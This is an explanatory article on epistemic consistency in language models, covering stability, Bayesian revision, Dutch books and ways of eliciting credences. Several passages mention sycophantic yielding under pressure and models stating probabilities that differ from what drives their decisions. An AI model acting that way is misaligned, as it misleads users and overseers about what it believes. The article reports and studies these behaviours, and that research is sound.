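# Epistemic consistency in language models: stability under fixed premises and revision under evidence

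## What it means for a model to be epistemically consistent

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and that answers questions by producing such pieces one after another. Nothing in that procedure guarantees that two of its answers fit together. A model may rate a mixture of medicines as dangerous in one conversation and harmless in the next, or drop a correct answer because the user sounded doubtful. A model is epistemically consistent if it keeps its position while the relevant premises stay the same, and revises that position as far as the evidence warrants when they change. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief.)

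Betz and Richardson (2023) argue in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* that the skills of a rational language model include producing stable, globally consistent output and adjusting earlier output in light of new evidence. These skills have since become more important in practice, because laboratories now build agents that run experiments and read the results. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) argue in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that such an agent must keep updating the probabilities of its hypotheses as results come in. Philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs, but we can compare the positions a model's outputs express without settling that question.

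### The two demands

Let E be the premises and evidence an answer is based on. A premise is a statement the model has accepted or been told to accept.

Fixed-premise stability requires a model to give compatible answers under any change that leaves the relevant content of E the same. Such changes include rewording the question, moving it from a chat into an exam paper, and reordering the evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) states that if stated probabilities are to behave like beliefs, rearranging a fixed set of evidence should make no material difference to the result.

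Compatible answers need not be identical. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes compatibility in terms of the obligations that an answer creates. A model that names Paris as the capital of France is obliged to answer "France" when a quiz asks which country Paris is in. Some obligations only rule answers out. A model that judges a proof faulty may not submit that proof as its own solution, but it may submit any other. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare two prompts only if neither contradicts what the other presupposes and neither supplies information that the other lacks. A model that changes its answer when the prompt switches from Euclidean to hyperbolic geometry is therefore not unstable, because the two prompts are not comparable.

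Whether a changed answer is classed as instability or revision can depend on how the tester defines new information. Arkoudas and Batzoglou count as new only what did not appear in the model's training text. By that definition, a reminder of a well-known fact adds nothing to E, and an answer that changes after the reminder is unstable. A tester who puts into E only what the conversation contains would class the same change as revision. Either definition is defensible, but a stability score means little until the tester has chosen one.

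Evidence-driven revision requires the answer to match what a stated norm prescribes after E grows or shrinks. For proofs the norm is logic; for degrees of belief it is usually Bayes's rule. The norm has to be stated because no single norm covers every conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats Bayesian updating as an idealised reference and does not offer a universal rule for when, or by how much, a model should revise, because the quantities required to apply the rule are usually unknown in ordinary conversation. Often the norm prescribes no change, because the new fact is irrelevant or repeats an old one. E can also shrink when a user withdraws a premise without asserting its opposite, a case covered by the formal theory of belief change.

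Philosophers distinguish synchronic rationality, which concerns the beliefs held at one time, from diachronic rationality, which concerns how beliefs change. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, apply this distinction to language models. It does not quite match the distinction between stability and revision, because a model can answer at different times from the same evidence. If two chats a week apart contain exactly the same evidence, the answers should agree.

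The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) notes that reasoners also retract conclusions without new information, when they find an inconsistency in what they already had. A model that rereads its own proof and corrects a mistake changes its answer although E has not changed. The definition reasonably counts this as a failure of stability, since one of the two answers was wrong for that E. But the fault lies in the earlier answer, and nobody would want the model to have kept it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou concede that a model that makes the same mistake in every context has no means of correcting itself. They still rank stability as the more valuable property, partly because an outside checker can do the correcting.

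### Two imaginary models

A model that always repeated its first answer would get a perfect score on any test that measures only stability. It would give the same answer if the user reworded the question, shuffled the documents, or argued with it for an hour. But it would also give that answer after the user had uploaded a document that refutes it.

A yielding model would adopt whatever the latest message suggests. Because it would accept every correction, it would also get a perfect score on a test that counts corrected mistakes. But it would give up correct answers whenever someone questioned them.

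*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a two-turn test that distinguishes a good reasoner from both the frozen model and the yielding model. Unsupported yielding is how often a model drops an initially correct answer under pushback that contains no new information. Rational updating is how often it corrects an initially wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. The frozen model would score 0% on both rates and the yielding model 100% on both, while a good reasoner yields rarely and updates often. Ma and colleagues found that training a real model to resist pressure often damages its ability to update, so a developer who optimises only the yielding rate may be pushing the model towards the frozen one.

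Finer measures have the same loophole. Betz and Richardson noticed that when the evidence has little bearing on a statement, a model can trivially satisfy their Bayesian metrics by barely changing its credence (its degree of belief, between 0 and 1) in that statement. They therefore analyzed only statements for which the evidence ought to make a substantial difference.

A model can score well on both rates without assessing what the notes say. Suppose a third model accepts anything labelled "reference note" and ignores everything else. It would do very well in the pressure condition that Ma and colleagues use, and also in their labelled-note condition, because the notes there support the correct answer. To detect this, a tester would need notes that are false or irrelevant.

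### Three kinds of inference and one bent key

How a new fact should affect an answer depends on the kind of inference behind the answer. For example, suppose a museum has a box of keys in its hallway and a locked archive door at the end. In each version of this example, we later learn that the brass key is badly bent.

Suppose first that every key in the box opens the archive door, and that the brass key is in the box. It follows that the brass key opens the archive door. This is deduction, inference whose conclusion must be true if the premises are. The conclusion still follows if we add the premise that the brass key is bent. Someone who learns this may doubt that *every* key in the box opens the door, but giving up that premise changes E, and the inference from the original premises remains valid. Logicians call this property monotony: if a conclusion follows from a set of premises, it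 also follows from that set plus anything else.

Monotony holds even if the added premise contradicts the old ones. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the original conclusion still follows, and so does its negation. This doesn't help anyone decide which premise to drop.

In the next version, nobody has stated a rule about the keys. The caretaker has tried nine of the ten, all straight, and each one opened the door, so she expects the tenth, the brass key, to open it too. This is induction, which is inference from observed cases to a general rule or, as here, to a further case. Learning that the brass key is bent should lower her confidence a good deal, because nine straight keys are a poor sample for predicting whether a bent one will work. Her nine observations are still correct, but they are weaker evidence about this key than she had supposed.

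Abduction is inference from observations to the hypothesis that best explains them. Suppose the archive door was locked last night, but this morning it is open and the brass key is missing from the box. The best explanation seems to be that somebody used the key to unlock the door. If we then learn that the key was badly bent, and so unlikely to turn in a lock, another explanation may be better, perhaps that an intruder picked the lock and took the key on the way out. The best explanation changes even though the original observations still hold. *Abduction* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives another example. Tim and Harry end their friendship after a terrible row, and then somebody sees them jogging together. We infer that they have made up, until we learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss.

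Conclusions of the last two kinds are defeasible, which means they are reasonable now but the reasoner may withdraw them after learning more. New information does not undermine a valid deductive conclusion as long as the premises stay in place.

Defeasible conclusions should still survive most new facts, and the definitions of induction and abduction in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) help to show when. The paper defines induction as choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits all the observed examples. If a new example also fits the chosen hypothesis, that hypothesis is still the simplest one left and should be kept. If the example doesn't fit, the hypothesis must be rejected. The paper defines abduction as choosing the most probable hypothesis that, combined with background knowledge, entails the observations. A new fact can therefore overturn the leading explanation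 without contradicting it, by making a rival more probable. The entailment condition is stricter than everyday usage, which accepts an intruder with the brass key as an explanation for the open door. The intruder could have shut the door again, so the hypothesis makes an open door likely rather than certain.

The line between induction and abduction is also less sharp than the museum suggests. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others may conclude that all elephants are grey because that would best *explain* what they have seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this inference as abduction, although it rests on a count. The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further and treated induction as a special type of abduction.

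### How far a credence should move

"Lower her confidence a good deal" is vague, and Bayes's rule replaces it with a number. The rule links a prior, the credence before a piece of evidence, to a posterior, the credence after it. Its shortest form uses odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. LessWrong's *Bayes' rule*, an explainer on a discussion forum about reasoning, gives it in one line: multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a hypothesis H and evidence e:

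P(H | e) / P(not-H | e) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | not-H)]

In the museum example, an investigator gives a credence of 0.30 to the hypothesis that somebody opened the archive with the brass key. She then finds fresh scratches around the keyhole. Suppose scratches have a probability of 0.8 if somebody used that key and 0.2 if nobody did, a likelihood ratio of 4. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by 4 gives posterior odds of about 1.71, which correspond to a probability of 1.71/2.71, or about 0.63.

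A Bayesian adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the log-odds, and researchers call this change the weight of evidence. It is the same whatever the prior, but the resulting change in probability depends on the prior. An investigator who started at 0.90 would rise only to about 0.97 on seeing the same scratches, a gain of 7 percentage points compared with her colleague's 33. The size of a change in probability is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has overreacted.

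When evidence arrives piece by piece, each posterior becomes the next prior. The likelihood ratios multiply, and their product is the same in any order, so a reasoner who follows the rule automatically meets the stability requirement about order. Multiplying the ratios this way assumes, as Filbry and colleagues make explicit, that the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose a guard now reports scratches too, but only because the investigator told him about them. His report is equally probable under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the investigator's credence should stay at 0.63. A model that counted the report as a second discovery would raise its credence to about 0.87.

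Not everyone accepts the rule as the only rational way to change one's mind. Betz and Richardson point out that rules for change over time need more demanding arguments than rules for beliefs held at one moment. They also note that some non-Bayesian philosophers permit keeping the same credence in the hypothesis and revising one's view of what the evidence implies. The investigator would stay at 0.30 and decide that scratches mean little after all. Bayesians forbid this. Without some limit on such revisions, one could always excuse the frozen model's failure to update.

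A further requirement, the martingale property, is that a reasoner's present credence equal the average of the credences it expects to hold after seeing evidence that has not yet arrived. Before she looks at the keyhole, the investigator expects to find scratches with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, in which case her credence will rise to 0.63. With probability 0.62 she will find none, and her credence will drop to about 0.10. The average is 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.30 (allowing for rounding), which is her present credence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains that a reasoner should already have made any update it could predict on average.

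He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, express the property as an expected change of zero given the prior. They also describe it as unpredictability in the direction of an update, which is looser than their formula. The investigator knows that her credence is more likely to fall than rise next, but the falls are smaller than the rises, so the two cancel on average. The frozen model also passes this test, since a credence that never changes has an average change of zero.

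### Consistency, truth and calibration

A set of beliefs is coherent if it obeys the laws of logic or probability. Filbry and colleagues give a minimal example of incoherence, in which an agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. If the agent buys a ticket on each outcome at those prices, and the winning ticket pays 1, it spends 1.10 and gets back 1 whichever outcome occurs. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

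A model's beliefs can be coherent without being true. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. The forecasts are perfectly coherent but useless. Stable answers can also be false, since a model can give the same wrong date for a battle under every wording anyone tries. Hofweber and colleagues nonetheless hold that something is a belief because it is subject to a standard of truth, so a false belief is defective however well it fits with the model's other beliefs.

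Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a model assigns 0.30 to each of a hundred events and thirty of them happen, it is well calibrated on that set. Checking calibration requires the outcomes, whereas coherence can be checked from the forecasts and their logical relations alone. A model can also be calibrated without responding to evidence. For example, a model that ignores current weather data and forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day will be calibrated over the long run, even though it never revises its forecast.

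Coherence and accuracy tend to go together in practice. Across fifteen models that forecast stock returns, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy as measured by the Brier score (the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened). But the most accurate model is not always the most consistent. In one group of models that *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* compares, the one with the best Brier score also had the largest bias from the position of a piece of evidence. The bias was small, about one decibel, or a factor of roughly 1.26 in the odds.

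Epistemic consistency is easily confused with "self-consistency," which engineers use to mean a decoding method, a way of turning a model's probabilities into an answer. The method runs the same prompt many times, with the model reasoning afresh each time, and returns the most common final answer. This removes some of the randomness of single runs and often improves accuracy, but it does not compare answers across different wordings or introduce new evidence between runs. If seven runs in ten give the same wrong date, the method returns that date. If rewording the prompt reduces those seven to three, the method may return a different date with the same apparent confidence.

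## How a model's beliefs are read from its outputs

Testers cannot directly read a language model's credence in a statement. Before they can check whether a credence stayed the same or changed by the right amount, they have to choose a procedure for obtaining it, which researchers call elicitation. Researchers use six main procedures, which can give different numbers for the same model and statement, so an apparent inconsistency may come from the procedure.

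### Six procedures

The simplest way to read a model's belief is to ask a yes-or-no question and treat the answer as the belief. But a "no" doesn't distinguish near-certainty from a slight leaning, and it can make coherent probabilities look contradictory, as an example from Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* shows. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether a bridge will open in April, 0.4 for May, and 0.8 for April or May. These probabilities are coherent, but if the software always outputs the more probable word, the model will answer that the bridge won't open in April, won't open in May, and will open in April or May.

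A tester can recover some of the lost detail by asking the same question many times. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues drew 100 answers per question and used the share that agreed with the model's default answer as its confidence in that answer. This assumes that variation in the answers reflects uncertainty about the subject, but the variation also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks words. For a one-word answer, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time at temperature 1 will do so about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 60% at temperature 2, even though it has learned nothing new about the subject.

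For short answers, testers can skip the sampling and read the probabilities that the model computes for its next token (a word or piece of a word). Hofweber and colleagues turn these into a credence by asking "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all assenting replies, such as "yes" and "sure", to get as(p), and do the same for dissenting replies to get ds(p). The credence is then

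cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)]

If assent has a probability of 0.50, dissent 0.25 and evasive replies the remaining 0.25, the credence is 0.50/0.75, or 0.67, because the formula leaves out evasions. The credence is also 0.67 if assent has 0.02, dissent 0.01 and evasions 0.97, so the formula can produce a firm-looking credence from replies the model would almost never give. The formula also assumes that the model doesn't lie. Hofweber and colleagues call what they measure "revealed belief", and they exclude models that have learned to answer contrary to what they believe.

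A tester can get a stated probability from any model that produces text by asking for a number. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, cite evidence that such numbers are better calibrated than token probabilities. But the model still has to predict the number as text. In another of Goldstein's examples, a model asked "How likely is it?" assigns probability 0.4 to the reply "30%", 0.3 to "10%" and 0.3 to "20%". It will output "30%", although the average of the three, weighted by probability, is 21%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, also warn that fine-tuning may teach a model to state distorted probabilities while basing its decisions on different quantities.

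Economists often prefer to infer beliefs from choices. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) objects that a language model cannot receive the dollar, and that it is unclear whether the model would care about money if it could. A tester who infers a credence from a bet therefore has to assume that the model has adopted the goal written in the prompt. The tester also has to assume that the model can work out the best bet, since bad arithmetic would look like a strange belief.

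The remaining procedure uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a sentence, instead of its output. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the sentence is true. This method assumes that the pattern the probe finds represents truth, but it could be anything that coincides with truth in the training sentences, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes whose test sentences included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Probes also usually need labels from people, and Yamin and colleagues point out that these labels bring outside information into what is supposed to be a measurement of the model.

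### The dispute over whether models have beliefs

All six procedures produce a result whether or not the model believes anything. Philosophers disagree about what would make the result a belief and whether incoherence would then be a fault.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether standards of rationality apply to a model depends on how developers trained it. A pre-trained model has learned only to predict text that matches its training data. That data is full of contradictions, so a model that reproduces them is doing what it was trained to do. Such a model is *arational*, like a toaster, because standards of rationality don't apply to it. If developers then train the model for truthfulness, for instance by having people reward truthful answers, its internal states can acquire truth as their aim. Those states should then not contradict one another, because the world contains no contradictions.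 Hofweber and colleagues extend this argument to models trained on text chosen for being true, and to models connected to the world through a camera. They concede that human raters may only reward what the raters *believe* to be true.

The philosopher James Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the world is like, so an agent that aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent. Suppose, for example, that a model has a credence of 0.6 in p and also 0.6 in not-p. Exactly one of the two is true, so the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.50 either way.

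Hofweber and colleagues do not extend this to changes over time, because they hold that Bayesian updating is not yet a norm for language models. Without perception, they argue, it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. If that were right, many tests of revision would hold models to a standard that doesn't apply to them. But people also learn from written reports, and a tester can stipulate that a laboratory result in the prompt is evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein leave the matter open, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some coherence over time within a single conversation.

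Herrmann and Levinstein also put less weight on what training aims at. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and we track the truth in some domains as a by-product; a text predictor might do the same. They therefore ask what an internal representation would have to do to count as belief-like, and set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

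- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic or probability, and it is the same for "the cup is to the right of the dog" as for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

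Accuracy and coherence, even together, are not enough to show that a representation tracks truth, because one that tracks what most Westerners believe could satisfy both on a typical test set. There is weak evidence against uniformity, since researchers found that the direction representing truth seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. Testing whether the model uses the representation requires an intervention. For example, an experimenter could push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and then check whether the model recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

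Goldstein argues that no amount of training can make a language model ideally rational. Return to the bridge, and suppose the model's probability is divided among three views of when it will open:

| Weight | April | May | April or May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the tester asks each question in a fresh conversation and the software outputs the most probable reply, the model will answer 30% for April and 40% for May. It will also answer 30% for "April or May", because two of the views give that figure and together outweigh the first. If the model trades at those prices, using tickets that pay $100 if the event happens, it buys April for $30 and May for $40, sells "April or May" for $30, and loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the views and get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent.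 Goldstein constructs a similar case for preferences, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The argument has two weak points. The first, which Goldstein grants, is that a model can stay coherent within one conversation by taking its earlier answers into account. The second is that the argument requires the model to be unsure which number to output. A model that first worked out the average and then put nearly all its probability on "21%" would avoid the problem. Goldstein replies that training biases models towards spreading their probability, but a bias falls short of the guarantee in the paper's title. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) shows that the losses occur in practice by constructing bets and sequences of trades that extract money from language models. It also finds that interventions can change how often models are incoherent in this way.

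Goldstein objects more generally to using token probabilities and probes to measure beliefs. In people, beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, whereas a language model selects its output by how probable that output is. On this view, an internal number could obey every law of probability and still not function as a belief.

Atwell and colleagues avoid the dispute by using "beliefs" to mean elicited probability estimates, which they treat as "behavioral commitments". If a model gives a hypothesis 0.70, and then 0.95 after the user expresses an opinion but supplies no evidence, they count the change as a fault in the observable output. They reason that a model whose stated estimates don't follow the evidence is a poor aid to decisions, even if its internal representations are sound. This definition is the most useful one for most consistency experiments because it covers only what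 they measure.

Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, draws on David Hume to argue that Bayes's rule also leaves a good deal unexplained. The rule redistributes probability over hypotheses that the learner already has. It doesn't explain how the learner came to understand them, how it applies them to a new task, or what makes it believe a conclusion rather than merely suppose it. Wu illustrates the gap with two programs that each learn from one example whether a hidden switch is on, then report the correct probability. Their task is to flip a binary digit if the switch is on. One program does so, while the other always returns the digit unchanged and fails whenever the switch is on. Because their probability reports are identical, the reports cannot reveal which program uses what it has learned. Even a correct and useful calculation need not express a belief, since a scientist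 can make predictions from a theory she thinks is false.

### Betting against a stated credence

Pal and colleagues tested whether a model's elicited credence predicts how it bets. They took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after 1 January 2025 and attracted at least 100 forecasters. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They obtained credences from seven models, both from stated probabilities and from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". Then they showed each model the crowd's probability as a market price and asked it to bet so as to maximise either expected money or the expected logarithm of money.

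The best bet depends on the bettor's goal. Let q be the credence in Yes and m the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is Yes. If q is greater than m, a bettor who cares only about expected money should stake everything on Yes. A bettor with logarithmic utility should follow the Kelly criterion and stake a fraction (q − m)/(1 − m) of the money. With $100, a price of 0.454 and a credence of 0.554, that fraction is 0.100/0.546, or about $18.30. If q is less than m, both bettors should bet on No. A model that is only bad at sizing bets should therefore still choose the right side.

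The side a model bet on matched its elicited credence at most 79% of the time, whatever the model, goal or elicitation method. In many of these combinations, the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. Random betting would match about half the time, so noise alone is a poor explanation for a rate well below that. The bets were also fairly steady, with a correlation of around 85–90% between the sides a model chose under the two goals. Misunderstanding betting can't explain the mismatch in the stronger models either, because every model except the small Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side when Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at prices of 0.25 and 0.75.

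The elicited credences predicted the bets poorly, but the design doesn't establish that the models bet against what they believed. The betting prompt showed the market price and asked for a fresh estimate. Moving the estimate partway towards the price would shrink a bet without reversing it. But the prompt also let the model reason, whereas the token-probability question allowed only a single letter. If reasoning moved the estimate to the other side of the price, the bet would match the new estimate and contradict the earlier one. For a credence close to the price, a shift of a percentage point or two would be enough. The paper is also inconsistent about the prompt. According to the main text, models were told that the market is fair, but in the printed prompt it is described as inefficient. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the 79% ceiling shouldn't be assumed to hold for current ones.

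### Checking stated probabilities against diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues designed a test that doesn't require the tester to know what the model is trying to achieve. They describe a patient to the model and ask for the probability that the patient has a condition. They ask the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer in a separate conversation, so that the stated probability can't influence the decision.

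Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease and diagnoses twenty of them. If that probability reflects everything the model has worked out about whether each patient is ill, those twenty should be ill no more often than the other eighty. If they are ill more often, the model used information in its decisions that its stated probability left out. The formal condition, sufficiency, requires the model's action to be independent of the patient's true state given the stated probability. A second condition, monotonicity, requires the model's choices to shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that data meeting both conditions could have come from a roughly rational agent whose beliefs matched the stated probabilities.

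The test covered four diagnosis tasks. The tasks on structural heart disease and diabetes used real patient data, and those on fever and crying in children used probability models built by a medical expert. The models tested were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times.

All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues trained a predictor of the true diagnosis on the stated probability alone, then added the model's decision as a second input. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5–6% for the other three settings. Monotonicity held better, with nine combinations strictly monotone and six compatible with a weaker version. The remaining combination, Llama on fever, violated the weaker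 version too.

Yamin and colleagues describe the failures as the model knowing more than it states. Part of the gap could instead come from imprecision in the stated probability. If that probability varies from run to run, or if the model rounds it to the nearest ten percent, it is a noisy measure of whatever drives the decision. The decision would then carry information about the patient that the stated probability lacks, even if both came from the same assessment.

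Passing the decision tests would not have proved much either, because an agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would meet the sufficiency condition, and a sophisticated enough deceiver could meet both conditions. Decision tests also don't replace tests of coherence. Yamin and colleagues tested the martingale property, using one more patient attribute as the future evidence, and found that models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

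### When two procedures disagree

The way confidence is measured can reverse a finding. Pal and colleagues also measured whether models are more likely to keep an answer under challenge when they are more confident in it, on a scale from −1 to 1. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when confidence was estimated from repeated samples, meaning it kept its more confident answers more often. When confidence came from token probabilities, the score was −0.89, meaning it gave up its more confident answers more often.

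A disagreement like this shows that the two numbers are not interchangeable and that at least one of them is a poor guide to the behaviour in question, but not which one. It doesn't show that the model is lying, which would require evidence of a belief that its answer contradicts. It also doesn't show that the model has no beliefs, since people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. The gap may exist because one prompt contained more information or left more room for reasoning, or it may be no larger than the variation between repeated runs of a single procedure. If a tester rules out these explanations, the gap is evidence that no single credence governs both outputs.

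The minimum precaution in a test of revision is to use the same procedure before and after the evidence arrives, but this removes only some distortions. If the procedure multiplies the odds by a constant, it gives the wrong credences but the right weight of evidence, because the constant cancels. If it raises the odds to a power, as a change of temperature does, it gets both wrong. For example, suppose a model correctly moves from 0.30 to 0.63 on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the tester reads its credence from the share of "yes" answers at temperature 0.5, the odds are squared at both points, and the model will seem to have used a ratio of 16.

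## Keeping the same stance when nothing relevant has changed

A tester can check whether a model gives the same date for a battle under two wordings of the question by comparing the two answers, without knowing the correct date. Testers can therefore check fixed-premise stability even on questions that nobody can answer yet, such as who will win the next election.

### Checks that need no answer key

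The simplest check is to paraphrase a question, since both wordings should get the same answer. Another is to negate a statement, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Other rules of probability give further checks, such as the rule that an event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it. Related facts also constrain each other, so a model that accepts "Oslo is in Norway" should reject "Oslo is in Sweden". If a model breaks one of these constraints, at least one of its answers is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. A model that accepts both a statement and its negation in 20 out of 100 pairs has made at least 20 mistakes.

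Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, combined several of these checks in a set of ten linked questions. Each of their 160 items has three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In most items, for example, a sentence follows from another sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked once which of the three applies. Let s, n and d be the probabilities of "yes" to the three questions about a label. Coherent answers satisfy

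s + n = 1,  d = n,  s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1

and the multiple-choice question should give each label the same probability as its yes-or-no question does.

The test compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model with public weights. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when the testers read them from its first token. In 196 of 480 pairs, the first-token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. Qwen therefore looks more than twice as incoherent when its probabilities are read from the first token as when it states them.

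Random variation between runs can also produce a gap, but Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and found that its incoherence was about five times what such noise would produce. The ranking also depends on the measure used. Jev had a smaller average gap than Qwen's stated probabilities, but its gap exceeded 0.1 more often, in 19.0% of pairs against 11.9%. Neither model is representative of all others, since the paper cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation constraint almost perfectly.

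### Dutch books from real forecasts

The Dutch book described earlier, with tickets at 0.6 and 0.5, also occurs in practice. When Filbry and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct about the 2028 US presidential election, it gave a 60% probability that a Democrat would win and, in a separate chat, a 50% probability that somebody who is *not* a Democrat would win. To see what this costs, let q be the model's credence in an event and s its stake, positive if it buys a ticket and negative if it sells one. The ticket pays 1 if the event happens. Over several tickets,

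total payoff = sum of s × (1 if the event happens, otherwise 0, minus q)

If the model buys both tickets, its payoff when a Democrat wins is (1 − 0.6) + (0 − 0.5) = −0.10, and it loses the same amount when a Democrat doesn't win. If its credences were 0.4 and 0.5, a bookmaker would reverse the stakes, so the model would sell both tickets for 0.90 and pay out 1. A bookmaker can choose stakes that guarantee the model a loss if and only if its credences violate the rules of probability. The calculation assumes that the model would buy or sell each ticket at its stated credence.

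Violating other constraints leads to losses in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 3% to at least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% to a death toll reaching "four figures". A bookmaker could buy a ticket on the first wording from the model for 3 cents, sell it a ticket on the second for 10 cents, and keep the 7 cents whatever happened. Gemini also gave 80% to Nvidia's share price closing below $150 on some day in 2026 and 90% to it closing below $140, although every close below $140 is also below $150. If the model buys the $140 ticket for 90 cents and sells the $150 ticket for 80 cents, it loses 10 cents, or $1.10 if the year's lowest close falls between the two prices.

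Filbry and colleagues built 30 such scenarios, ten for each constraint (rewording, negation and nested events), from questions in the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B, first asking each question in a separate chat and then asking all of a scenario's questions in one chat. In separate chats, almost every combination of model and constraint produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. In one chat, the violation rate fell sharply for all three models, to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one of the 30 for Gemma.

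### What persists between conversations

The paper concludes that the models can apply elementary probability rules but lack a persistent representation that different conversations could draw on. The drop within a chat supports the point about the rules. It is weaker evidence that the model has a settled opinion even within that chat, because once the first answer is visible, the model can satisfy the negation constraint by subtracting it from 1. In separate chats, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. If each chat had continued with the opposite question, Gemini could have answered 65% in the first and 12% in the second. Both chats would then be coherent, but their estimates for a blockade or quarantine would be 35% and 12%, a difference of 23 percentage points.

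The rates above 50% probably exaggerate how much the models' opinions differ between chats. Any deviation counts as a violation, however small, and the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so repeating an identical question could have produced different numbers. A scenario with nested events has six thresholds, and one pair in the wrong order is enough for a violation. At least one rewording also changes the question. Gemini gave 30% to courts *blocking* certain restrictions on mail-in ballots and 35% to courts *striking them down*, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Running each question repeatedly, as Li and colleagues did for Jev, would show how much of the incoherence is noise.

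Every conversation starts from the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but these only determine how likely each answer is, and the model samples a new answer in each chat. Two users who ask for the same forecast may therefore get different probabilities, and neither will see the conflict. Filbry and colleagues recommend that an AI scientist carry an explicit record of its beliefs from one conversation to the next. Their updating experiments didn't need such a record because the model received the hypotheses, priors and data in a single chat.

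### Adding statements that should make no difference

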